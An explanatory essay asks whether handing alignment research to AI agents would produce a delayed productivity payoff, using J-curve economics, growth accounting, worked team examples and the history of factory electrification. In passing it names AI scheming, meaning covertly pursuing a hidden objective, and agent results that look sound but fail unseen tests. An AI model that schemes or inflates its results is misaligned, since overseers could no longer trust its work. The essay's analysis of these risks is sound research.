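# Would automating alignment research with AI show a delayed productivity payoff?

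## The question and the terms it needs

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to check whether they do. AI companies now give growing parts of this research to AI agents, which are models that can write and run programs and work on a task for hours without a person prompting each step. The companies hope this will help alignment research keep pace with capabilities research, which tries to make AI systems able to do more. But when firms adopted earlier technologies, their measured productivity sometimes stalled or fell before it rose, and the same could happen in alignment research.

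A hypothetical safety team of ten people finishes twelve studies between January and June. In July it gives its experiments to AI agents, and it finishes only seven studies by the end of December. The agents may be bad at the work. The team may also have spent the autumn building isolated computers for the agents to run on and learning which of their results to trust, which could raise its output next year. Or the count may be misleading, since seven large studies can contain more research than twelve small ones. The head of the team has to decide whether the drop reflects failure, investment or a misleading count, and can't tell from the number of studies alone.

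Economists model the investment explanation using general purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have many uses, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Such a technology needs complementary investment, which is spending and effort on workflows, tools, skills and checking, before it delivers its full benefit. The lasting value of that investment is intangible capital, which ordinary output figures mostly leave out. For example, the hours that the safety team puts into its isolated computers count as an input, but the computers' new set-up doesn't appear in the list of finished studies. Measured productivity, which is output per hour or per dollar put in, can therefore fall below its trend first and rise above it later, a path economists call the productivity J-curve.

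### The work, and the part agents do

Some alignment researchers look for failures by putting a model in situations that might lead it to lie, flatter a user or cheat on a task, and checking what it does. Others build evaluations, which turn such a failure into a repeatable test with a score. Training a fix means changing the model so that its score improves and it stays useful. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does. Somebody also has to judge whether all the evidence together shows that the model is safe to release.

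People still do most of that last job. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an early stage of automation, illustrated with current work. Agents generate test environments, monitor models for misbehaviour and try to improve alignment scores. People choose the targets, decide how far a result generalises beyond the experiment, and assemble the overall safety assessment. This assessment estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The division of work isn't clean, because an agent that searches for failures also chooses which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to read a transcript and how to present the findings. These small choices affect the larger judgement about whether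 the experiment was valid.

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human help. Agents already do all of this for some alignment fixes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an agent reads the literature, proposes a method, trains a small model for about half an hour and receives a score. It repeats this cycle for up to two days.

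In interpretability, the change seems to lie more in the chores between having an idea and testing it. In the essay *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a researcher in that area guesses how much those chores matter. The researcher thinks that even if AI models stopped improving, six to twelve months of work on tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act) could bring a speed-up of three to five over the pace of a year before. A speed-up is how many times faster work gets done with AI than without it, so 1 means no change and anything below 1 means slower. The guess covers only one research direction, but it illustrates complementary investment well because all of the expected gain comes from what people build around the model.

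### Assistance and full automation

Claims that AI "does" research can mean very different things. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it assists, speeding up parts of the task while a person directs and reviews everything. At 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Full automation of alignment research would mean a 5 on every task the field needs. If any task rates lower, some of the work cannot proceed without people.

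OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an arrangement well short of full automation. The company says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do a clearly specified piece of research under human direction, even one that would take an experienced person a few days. Staff still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and they decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system. OpenAI has a separate goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

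Two further distinctions help with borderline cases. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* separates pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a process that people designed, from research automation, in which it also comes up with the ideas. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), separates the ability to do the work from the authority to do it alone. Even if AI could perform every cognitive task in alignment research as well as the best human experts, people might still supervise and evaluate its work. He uses "hand-off" for the point at which people stop playing any meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe and good.

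These differences affect when any payoff arrives. A researcher who uses AI as an assistant mainly has to learn when to rely on it. A team that lets agents lead needs secure places to run them, monitoring, and a way to review far more results than it used to produce. The team may therefore have to adjust more than once, and an easy switch to AI assistance would be weak evidence that the switch to full automation will be easy.

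### Why the output is hard to count

Measured output is whatever people count, such as papers, experiments, benchmark gains, or merged code (code a team has accepted into its main program). True output is correct and useful progress on the research problem, whether or not anyone counts it. In capabilities research the two stay fairly close. Researchers train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat, and Bowkis and colleagues note that the properties they aim at are generally easy to measure. Alignment researchers have no equivalent signal, because they cannot release a possibly dangerous model into a setting where it could do serious harm just to see what happens. Instead they use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internals and trials on weaker models, and must judge what the results imply.

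That judgement is a fuzzy task. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, rest on judgement about which experts may disagree. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear tests of success. Carlsmith similarly sorts kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In "number-go-up" work, the main test is whether a metric improved. In "normal science", people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, they have little to go on except thinking about it. Carlsmith places much alignment research in normal science and some in conceptual research, where he considers humanity's record of clear progress much weaker.

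So far, agents have worked mainly on problems that can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents an "outcome-gradable" problem and said that most alignment research today is not outcome-gradable. Chen and colleagues likewise picked failures that have public benchmarks and left aside problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Anthropic's announcement of that work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though researchers can quantify common failures. A count of solved benchmarks will therefore overrepresent the part of the field that is easiest to measure.

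Everything else needs verification, which is the work of checking whether a result is correct and means what the researcher, human or AI, says it means. Agents create more of this work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes how the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, has begun to track its own automated research runs and analyse the logs to classify how the runs fail. Time spent this way doesn't increase the number of experiments completed, but it is needed to judge the value of the experiments.

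The available proxies for true output all have known faults. OpenAI warns that the amount of code its teams write is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody is sure how it relates to research progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, gives one reason. Suppose half of a researcher's time goes to work other than coding, and each piece of that work calls for a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding could then at most double the amount of code the researcher has a use for. If the amount grows much more than that, people are probably writing code they would not have bothered with before.

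Asking researchers is not a reliable way to measure their productivity. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report in which Anthropic relied on a survey of its own staff, thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the small sample, the coarse and poorly framed questions, and its own earlier research showing that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes another quantity, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. This would measure how far automation has gone, but a team could hand nearly all of its work to AI and still learn less than before.

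*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen possible measures, describes the limits of each, and recommends reading them together. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is more pessimistic. It concludes that today's evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of that evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

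### Four patterns that a count can confuse

The team that went from twelve studies to seven may have suffered a real fall, meaning that its true output dropped. In that case, the agents' experiments came back broken or pointless, people spent their time fixing them, and nothing they built along the way had lasting value. Reviewers who scored the old and new studies without knowing which were which would find the new ones no larger or better. Output would also stay below its trend after the team had finished building its tools and learning to use them.

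If only measured productivity had fallen, the records would look different. Suppose they show that four-tenths of the team's hours went into tools, evaluations and training. The remaining hours, equal to the work of six people, yielded seven studies, or about 1.2 per person, the same rate as before. Economists count a new machine as output in the year it is built. By the same principle, the tools count as part of the team's output for the half-year, provided they were worth building. If they were, output per hour later rises above the old trend, as in the J-curve. If it never does, the fall in productivity was real. After six months an observer may be unable to tell which happened, and a company that needs findings before next month's release will have fewer of them in either case.

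Agents may also cause no fall. The count would then hold steady or rise from the first months, and the findings would survive checking as often as before. Showing this requires a comparison with similar work done without agents, because other things change at the same time. If a neighbouring team that used no agents also dropped from twelve studies to seven, perhaps because the company had moved computing power to a product launch, the agents probably didn't cause the first team's drop.

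The remaining pattern is a false boom, in which the count rises while true output lags. If the team had finished thirty studies by December, nobody would have asked its head for an explanation. The signs of a false boom would be a growing pile of unreviewed results, gains that vanish on tests the agents did not train for, and more errors found when somebody rechecks old work. One measure that Chan and colleagues propose fits this case closely. A company would record what proportion of its AI-made research outputs turn out to have defects, broken down by how much oversight each output had received. A false boom can also end in an apparent slump, because the count falls once the team starts checking properly and withdraws its bad results, even though the research is improving.

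### One task, one team, the whole field

Much of the disagreement about how much AI speeds up research arises because people measure at different levels. At the level of a task, they can measure how long one person needs to write and run one experiment. For a team, the measure might be what ten people learn in half a year, and for the field, how much closer researchers everywhere have come to making AI systems reliable.

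Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much a team speeds up when one of its tasks gets faster. If a task used to take a share *p* of the team's time and now goes *s* times faster, the team's speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). For example, if experiments took half the team's time and agents now run them ten times faster, the team becomes about 1.8 times faster, because the other half of the work has not changed and now limits the team's speed. This has happened at Anthropic, where human review of code became the constraint once AI produced the code faster, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

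The formula leaves out the new work that agents create. Let *c* be the time people spend supervising agents, checking results and building tools, as a share of the team's original total, and add it to the bottom of the fraction. With *c* at one half, the speed-up in the example drops from 1.8 to 0.95, so the team is slightly slower overall despite a tenfold gain on the task. If *c* is mostly building and learning, it should shrink over time and the loss should turn into a gain. Checking may not shrink, since more results require more checking.

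How much a faster team speeds up its whole field is even more uncertain. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* distinguishes between speeding up research labour, progress in AI software and AI progress overall, because limited computing power can hold back the last two even when labour is plentiful. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guesses that overall AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster. It contrasts this with an estimate from Anthropic, which it reads as requiring them to work about forty times faster. Both figures concern AI progress in general. Alignment research probably depends less on very large training runs and more on judgement, so neither figure applies to it directly.

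Adding up teams' output also overstates what the field knows when the results depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails.

Alignment research also has to keep pace with capabilities research. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. If alignment research became twice as fast and capabilities research three times as fast, every alignment team could correctly report a twofold speed-up while safeguards fell further behind the systems that need them.

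## The economic theory of a delayed payoff

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models how that could happen. The dip in its J-curve is a measurement error that comes from not counting intangible capital. Other economists have modelled a real fall in output while people are building or learning. A research group that adopts AI agents could both produce less at first and fail to count the intangible capital it is building.

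### Productivity as a residual

Growth accounting starts from an equation for what an economy, or a research group, produces:

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*)

*Y* is counted output, *K* is capital such as machines, and *L* is labour. The function *F* describes how capital and labour combine, and doubling both doubles output. *A* is total factor productivity, which is how much people produce from a given amount of capital and labour together. Nobody can observe *A* directly. Economists calculate its growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting what capital and labour contributed. With *g* standing for a growth rate, that is

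*g*(*A*) = *g*(*Y*) − (*rK*/*Y*) × *g*(*K*) − (*wL*/*Y*) × *g*(*L*)

Here *r* is the price of using one unit of capital and *w* is the wage, so *rK*/*Y* and *wL*/*Y* are the shares of output that pay for capital and labour. These shares serve as weights because, in a perfectly competitive market, each input earns what it adds to output.

Suppose a research group finishes 6% more studies than last year, using 4% more staff time and 8% more computing. Staff time takes up three-quarters of its budget and computing the other quarter, so the extra staff time accounts for 3 percentage points of the growth and the extra computing for 2. The remaining point is growth in total factor productivity, which economists call the Solow residual. It includes the effect of better methods but also any counting errors, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeat an old description of it as a "measure of our ignorance".

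### When part of the work goes uncounted

Now suppose that some of the researchers spend the year building an evaluation suite. The suite is something the group has produced, and from next year it will also be something the group uses. The model therefore adds intangible capital to both sides of the equation:

*Y* + *φI* = *A*∗ × *F*∗(*K*, *U*, *L*)

The asterisks mark the version that includes intangible capital, so *A*∗ is true productivity and *A* is the ordinary method's estimate of it. Each symbol has a rough equivalent in a research group, and the examples below include an agent harness (the scaffolding around a model).

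| Symbol | In an economy | In a research group |
|---|---|---|
| *Y* | Output that statisticians count | Finished studies |
| *L* | Hours of work | Researchers' time |
| *K* | Machines and buildings | Computers and computing time |
| *U* | Intangible capital already in use | Existing evaluation suites, agent harnesses, review procedures and skill |
| *I* | New intangible capital made in the period | Tools, procedures and skill added this quarter |
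| *φ* | Value of one unit of *I*, in units of *Y* | How many studies one unit of new tools is worth |
| *η* | *φI* / (*Y* + *φI*), the uncounted share of all output | The share of everything the group made that isn't a study |

Leaving out the tools causes two errors in opposite directions. While researchers build an evaluation suite, only their hours appear in the accounts, so they look less productive than they are. Once the suite is in use, the extra studies appear but the suite's contribution does not, so the researchers look more productive than they are. The net error in measured growth is

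*g*(*A*) − *g*(*A*∗) = *η* × (*g*(*A*) − *g*(*I*)) + (1 − *η*) × *v* × *g*(*U*)

where *v* is what the intangible capital would earn if its users had to rent it, as a share of counted output. The part that begins with *η* is the missing output. It is negative whenever the making of new tools grows faster than measured productivity. The part that ends with *g*(*U*) is the hidden input, and it is positive as long as the stock of tools is growing. Measured growth is too low when the missing output is the larger of the two.

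That is likely soon after a new technology arrives. People are making a lot of new intangible capital but have little of it in use, so *v* is close to zero. Years later the stock is large, *v* has risen, and people are adding new capital more slowly. The hidden input is then larger than the hidden output, so measured growth is too high. Over time, the error falls below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J. This shape arises because people have to build a tool before they can use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the algebra alone does not force it.

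Statisticians can't observe *v*, and they usually don't observe capital's share of income either. They treat it as whatever labour is not paid, which mixes the earnings of intangible capital into it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for this, assume that intangible and ordinary capital grow at the same rate, and arrive at a simpler formula that they can apply to data:

*g*(*A*∗) = (1 − *η*) × *g*(*A*) + *η* × (*g*(*I*) − *g*(*K*))

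True growth is a weighted average of measured growth and the gap between the growth of intangible investment and the growth of capital, *g*(*I*) − *g*(*K*). Measured growth is therefore too low when it is smaller than this gap and too high when it is larger.

Suppose a tenth of output is intangible investment that the statistics don't count. Early on, intangible investment grows by 30% a year, capital by 5% and measured productivity by 1%. True productivity growth is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (30 − 5), or 3.4%. Some years later, intangible investment grows by only 4%, capital still by 5%, and measured productivity by 3%. True productivity growth is now 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (4 − 5), or 2.6%, so the statistics have gone from understating productivity growth to overstating it.

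If intangible investment and capital grow at the same pace, the error shrinks to *η* × *g*(*A*), or a tenth of a percentage point with the early figures. A large amount of intangible capital is therefore not enough to produce a J-curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no distortion from the intangible capital that accompanies American companies' R&D spending, because that spending had been steady for decades. They did find a distortion for computer hardware and a larger one for software.

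### A fault in the measurement

Syverson (2022), in a talk also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, calls the J-curve a "(mis-)measurement phenomenon". In the pure version of the model, nobody gets worse at their job, and productivity would show no dip if accountants could observe and price everything.

The count of studies doesn't have to fall either. In the early example above, measured productivity still grew by 1% a year, but more slowly than true productivity. A research group could likewise be on a J-curve while its count rose slowly, and an observer waiting for a drop would miss it.

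The model is hard to apply to a research group because someone has to put a value on the group's tools. For companies, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock market value. If a dollar's worth of computers goes with ten dollars of market value, they infer that the company also has nine dollars of training, processes and other intangible capital. An alignment team has no share price, so its head can value an evaluation suite at the researcher time it took to build, which assumes that the time was well spent, or wait to see how much the suite helps, which provides no estimate during the productivity dip.

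In the model, intangible capital also recovers its cost only on average, so a particular harness may never produce a return. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) makes the same point about companies. Training and reorganisation can precede gains, but weak early performance does not mean that gains will follow. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) is more hopeful about AI-assisted programming. It places the field at the bottom of a J-curve, with the tools adopted but the habits of specifying, verifying and governing the work still lagging behind. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the bottom can be identified only after output has started to rise.

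Another measurement error does not correct itself over time. Hornstein and Krusell (1996), in *Can Technology Improvements Cause Productivity Slowdowns?*, consider what happens when new equipment improves the quality of output but statisticians count mainly the quantity. Measured productivity then stays too low for as long as quality keeps rising at the new pace. If agents let a team run each study on ten models instead of one, but the team still counts studies, its measured productivity could look flat for years even though its work had improved. The figure would stay too low until the team changed what it counts.

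### Why output can really fall

If half a team spends a quarter building tools, the team will finish fewer studies that quarter, even if its output is measured perfectly. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998), by Helpman and Trajtenberg, models this kind of slowdown. In the model, a new general purpose technology has little effect until people have developed enough complementary inputs. Output and productivity grow slowly or even decline in the meantime, and faster growth follows. The cycle repeats with the next technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a related model by Jacobs and Nahuis in which the slowdown occurs because highly skilled workers shift their time from production to creating new knowledge. A similar shift seems likely in an alignment team, because the people who can build a trustworthy evaluation are often the people who would have run the next study.

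Investing quickly costs more than investing gradually. In the version of the model that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use to value firms, each extra unit of investment in a given period costs more output than the one before, which is why a company can't copy a rival's whole organisation overnight. They count these adjustment costs as part of the intangible capital, since a competitor would have to pay them too. Whether a fall in productivity is real or mismeasured therefore depends partly on definitions. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, put more weight on a real fall, and attribute the early losses of manufacturers that adopted AI to costly adjustment and "not just mismeasurement".

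People also work badly with unfamiliar tools. Hornstein and Krusell assume that every new piece of equipment starts out below its potential because its users are still learning to run it. When technology improves faster, more work moves to new equipment, and the average user knows less about the equipment they use. Productivity drops until their knowledge catches up. Hornstein and Krusell warn that the size of the drop depends on figures that nobody knows well, including the speed of learning.

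*1974* (Greenwood and Yorukoglu, 1997) describes the learning in more detail. In its model, a factory improves faster when more skilled staff work on adopting the new technology, and more slowly as it nears its full potential. If no skilled staff work on adoption, the factory gets worse. A new factory also starts from a lower level when technology is changing quickly, because its staff are less familiar with it. This assumption could matter a good deal for AI, where a team may get a new model several times a year. Most of the skill carries over if each model behaves much like the last, but if a model fails in new ways, the same skilled researchers have to learn again which of its results to trust.

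Whether learning a new technology causes a dip in output depends on what the technology demands of its users. In *Adjusting to a New Technology*, Helpman and Rangel (1998) find that a technology that needs more education than the old one always brings an initial fall. In a 1999 revision of the paper, they show that a technology that needs less training can bring either a fall or a boom. A fall is more likely when beginners are unproductive with the new technology and when experience raises their productivity quickly. Fast learning presumably matters because it makes it worth giving up more output now to gain experience. AI agents reduce the need to write code but increase the need for people who can tell a sound experiment from one that only looks sound. The theory gives a definite prediction, an initial fall, only if the added demand for judgement outweighs the saving in coding skill.

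Old and new methods may also run side by side for a long time. Atkeson and Kehoe (2006), in *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, attribute this to know-how tied to the old method. In their model, a new factory has the newest design but inexperienced staff, while an old factory has a worse design but years of know-how. Owners of old factories therefore rationally keep investing in them, and the economy changes slowly. From records of how American factories open, grow and close, Atkeson and Kehoe infer that learning continues in a factory for at least twenty years. Economists who measure learning by how output per worker and machine changes as a factory ages find much less of it, and with their figures the same model would give a quick transition.

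The delay therefore depends on how much people know about the old way of working. Atkeson and Kehoe calculate that computers would have spread as slowly as electricity did only if more than half the workforce had been in organisations with business practices over sixty years old. Many alignment methods are only a few years old, and a team that has used a procedure for eighteen months gives up little by dropping it. By this argument, the lag in alignment research should be short. But a research group has its own reason to run both methods, which is to check some of the agents' studies by repeating them by hand. These repeats take time and don't add to the count.

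### Twenty researchers build their tools

Twenty researchers finish 20 studies a quarter, one each. Five of them then spend two quarters building an evaluation suite and a harness for AI agents. The group finishes 15 studies in each of those quarters, which leaves it 10 short of where it would have been. When the tools are ready, all 20 go back to research, work 1.5 times as fast, and finish 30 studies a quarter. The group makes up the shortfall in the first quarter after the building ends, and finishes 10 more studies than before in every later quarter.

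Measured output per researcher falls from 1 to 0.75, then rises to 1.5. If the head of the group values the tools by the researcher time spent building them, the group produced 15 studies and 5 studies' worth of tools in each building quarter, so its true productivity never fell. The later rise is also partly an illusion. If the tools account for all 10 extra studies a quarter, the researchers have better equipment but are no more efficient than before. If the tools last four quarters, they yield 40 extra studies. At that value, which nobody could have known in advance, the group was producing the equivalent of 35 studies a quarter while counting only 15.

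In general, if *B* of a group's *N* researchers build for *T* quarters and the whole group then works *s* times as fast, the time needed to recover the shortfall after the building ends is

*BT* / (*N* × (*s* − 1)) quarters

This assumes that each researcher finishes one study a quarter at the old speed, and that a study finished in December is as useful as one finished in June. The second assumption fails if the company needed the result for a September release.

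The example favors the new tools by assuming that everybody uses them perfectly from the first day. If the researchers instead work at their old speed for the first quarter while they learn, at 1.25 times that speed in the second, and at 1.5 times in the third, they finish 20, 25 and 30 studies, and recovery takes two and a half quarters instead of one. If there is no learning period but four researchers spend the first quarter repeating agents' studies by hand, the other 16 finish 24 new studies, and recovery takes a little over one and a half quarters.

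Adding builders to finish sooner may not help much. With five builders, the group breaks even at the end of the third quarter. Ten could in principle do the same work in one quarter, and the group would then break even at the end of the second. But if the ten get in each other's way and need a quarter and a half, the shortfall grows to 15 studies and the group still breaks even at the end of the third quarter.

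The payoff also depends on how long the tools last. If new models make them useless after one quarter and the group has to rebuild, it finishes 15, 15 and 30 studies over each three-quarter cycle. That averages 20 a quarter, the same as without agents. If the tools last four quarters, the average is 25. A group that adopts every new model immediately could therefore spend most of its time rebuilding tools while its output is low, even though each investment would have paid off if the group had kept using the tools.

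A manager can also turn a temporary dip into a permanent loss. If the head of the group sees 15 studies at the end of the first quarter and sends the builders back to research, the group has lost five studies and has only half a harness. The head may conclude that agents don't help. Repenning and Sterman, in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, studied one company's attempts to improve two core processes and found that success depended on how managers explained poor performance during the delay between the investment and its reward. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of software developers at one company, cites a similar warning from earlier research that a company undermines the gains it wants when it demands more output from AI users without giving them time to build skill.

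### When no dip appears

Small changes to the example make the shortfall last much longer or remove it. The figures below are studies per quarter, and the group started at 20.

| What changes | While building | Afterwards | Quarters to recover after building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 30 | 1 |
| The finished tools give a speed-up of only 1.1 | 15 | 22 | 5 |
| Four researchers stay on to maintain the tools and check results | 15 | 24 | 2.5 |
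| Seven researchers stay on | 15 | 19.5 | Never |
| Agents make the other 15 researchers a third faster from the first day | 20 | 30 | No shortfall |
| Five temporary staff build the tools | 20 | 30 | No shortfall in studies |
| Agents build the tools and one researcher supervises | 19 | 30 | 0.2 |
| Agents build the tools unaided | 20 | 30 | No shortfall |

A large enough immediate gain hides the output lost to building. With five of 20 people away, the other 15 must work at least 20/15 times as fast, or a third faster, to keep the count from falling. The study of software developers distinguishes a one-time jump when a person adopts AI from a gain that grows as they use it. The size of the jump largely determines whether a dip appears, and the growing gain affects how quickly the group recovers.

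Hiring shifts the cost from lost studies to extra staff time. With five temporary staff, the group still finishes 20 studies a quarter, but output per person falls to 0.8 because the group now has 25 people. The ten extra quarters of staff time cost as much as ten studies would have, and the group recovers that cost in the first quarter after the building work ends, as in the original example. Recruits also need help, and if each of the five takes up a fifth of one researcher's time, the group finishes one fewer study a quarter.

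The theory was written for technologies that could not build their own complements, such as the electric motor, which needed people to redesign factories around it. AI agents can build some of theirs, for example by writing an evaluation suite or improving the harness they run in. If agents do all of the building, researchers keep working on studies, and neither the number of studies nor the output per researcher falls. Output per dollar may still fall because the group pays for the agents' computing time. Where computing is scarce, the studies may also slow down because agents that build tools compete with experiments for the same machines.

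Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a limiting case in which intangible capital alone produces only more intangible capital. The accounts then miss both the input and the output, and measured productivity in the rest of the economy is correct. Agents would come close to this case only if their work needed hardly any computing and no human attention. People still have to decide what an evaluation should test and whether it does, so the version with a supervising researcher is more realistic. The dip in that version, one study a quarter, would be hard to see.

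A group can also avoid a visible dip by spreading the work out. If one researcher builds tools for ten quarters, instead of five researchers building for two, the group still gives up ten studies, but its output falls only from 20 studies a quarter to 19. The drawback is that it waits two and a half years for its tools. A group that has always had a tools team can avoid the dip entirely. If five of its 20 researchers were already building tools before agents arrived, it was finishing 15 studies a quarter. When those five switch to building tools for agents, output stays at 15, then rises to 22.5 once the other researchers speed up. Steady investment left American research and development without a J-curve in the same way.

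In several of these cases the payoff is still late. The group that hires temporary staff finishes 20 studies a quarter for half a year and 30 a quarter after that. An observer who looked only for a dip would conclude after six months that the agents had made no difference.

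## Evidence from earlier technologies and from firms adopting AI

American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s. In a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", the economic historian Paul David compared this delay with the slow payoff from computers, and economists still use electricity as the standard example of a late payoff. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) recounts David's figures. In 1900, about twenty years after the first power stations opened, electric lamps lit 3% of American homes and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. Neither share reached half until around 1920.

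### Electric motors in the factory

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electric motors replaced. A steam engine or water wheel turned steel shafts that ran under the ceiling along the length of the factory, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft stopped a whole room.

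Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Early buyers used them to turn the existing shafts and changed little else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms in this way. Factories later divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. The next arrangement, called unit drive, gave each machine its own motor.

Unit drive let owners redesign the whole building. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster, and one department could change its layout without shutting down the rest. But replacing a working steam-powered factory was unprofitable, so much of the change waited for the investment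 boom of the 1920s. David's 1990 article adds that architects and engineers had to work out the details for many kinds of factory, and gained the necessary experience only by doing so.

The table combines Devine's productivity figures for manufacturing, in which 1879 equals 100, with the electric share of the power that drove machines.

| Year | Electric share of drive power | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
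|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 | None | 100 | 100 |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | About 78% | 322 | 75 |

Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright find that growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a shared cause. Industries that electrified more also tended to have larger gains in output per unit of capital.

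The figures show a late payoff but not much of a dip. Output per hour never fell between these dates. It grew by about 1.9% a year from 1879 to 1899, 1.2% a year over the next two decades and 5.6% a year in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital fell by 30% between 1899 and 1919. But it had also fallen by 30% in the previous twenty years, when factories had hardly any electric motors, so electrification may have contributed little to the later fall.

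Other changes also contributed to the productivity gains of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. David and Wright argue that employers became choosier about whom they hired and that workers stayed longer, which raised productivity alongside the new factories. Electricity had also become cheaper. In the early 1890s steam was still cheaper for factories that used a lot of power, according to Devine, and the price of electricity fell substantially only from about 1914. For large factories, then, part of the delay occurred because electricity was not yet worth buying, rather than because they needed time to learn or reorganise.

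Records of individual factories could help separate these causes, but the original returns from the national census of manufacturing no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina manufacturers between 1905 and 1926, notes that this loss has made it hard to measure how electricity affected the factories that adopted it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from totals for whole industries.

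Britain electrified later than the United States, but faster. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright attribute the speed to copying, which let British firms avoid many of the Americans' mistakes. But productivity growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, far below the American surge. One likely reason is that American secondary schools were producing workers who could readily learn new routines, while British apprenticeships were declining without a replacement.

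### Computers and the official statistics

American productivity growth picked up a few years after Solow's remark about computers. Measured total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.63% a year from 1995 to 2004, which made David's comparison look prescient, but by only 0.40% a year from 2005 to 2017.

The productivity payoff from computers did not come before 1995 partly because computers were still a small share of business equipment. David and Wright cite estimates that computers and related office machines supplied only 1.5% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and nearly 14% by 1990. With so small a share, computers could not have raised national productivity much, however well firms used them. David and Wright also point out that the personal computer was a general-purpose device that firms had to adapt to each task, so putting one on every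 desk did not directly raise its user's productivity.

In a later paper, David argues that the main explanations of the computer paradox are compatible, because a shift to a new general purpose technology is likely to produce all the effects they describe, including a delay while people invent the further applications that make it useful. That may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any period of slow productivity growth would fit it.

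Studies of individual firms provide better evidence that reorganisation matters. McElheran and colleagues review earlier research on predictive analytics, software that forecasts from past data. The software raised productivity only in some settings. The gains seem to have depended on whether a firm paid close attention to information from customers and suppliers, and whether a factory made a few products in large volumes.

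Economists can also estimate the cost of reorganisation from share prices. In a 2002 study, Brynjolfsson and two co-authors found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with roughly $12 of a company's market value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later used this result to correct the national statistics for uncounted intangible capital. They calculated that true total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software accounted for most of the gap, adding about 12.4% by the start of 2017, while computer hardware added 3.2% and research and development subtracted 1.6%.

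The estimate depends heavily on the market value assumed for computer investment. For research and development, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare spending with market value using the accounts of listed companies from 1962 to 2017. They had no similar data for computers, so they assumed that each dollar of hardware or software was associated with $10 of market value, slightly below the earlier estimate. That earlier estimate had a standard error of $4, so values from about $4 to $20 would be consistent with it. Assuming $5 instead of $10 would roughly halve the correction for software. Part of the extra market value may also reflect market power or investors' optimism.

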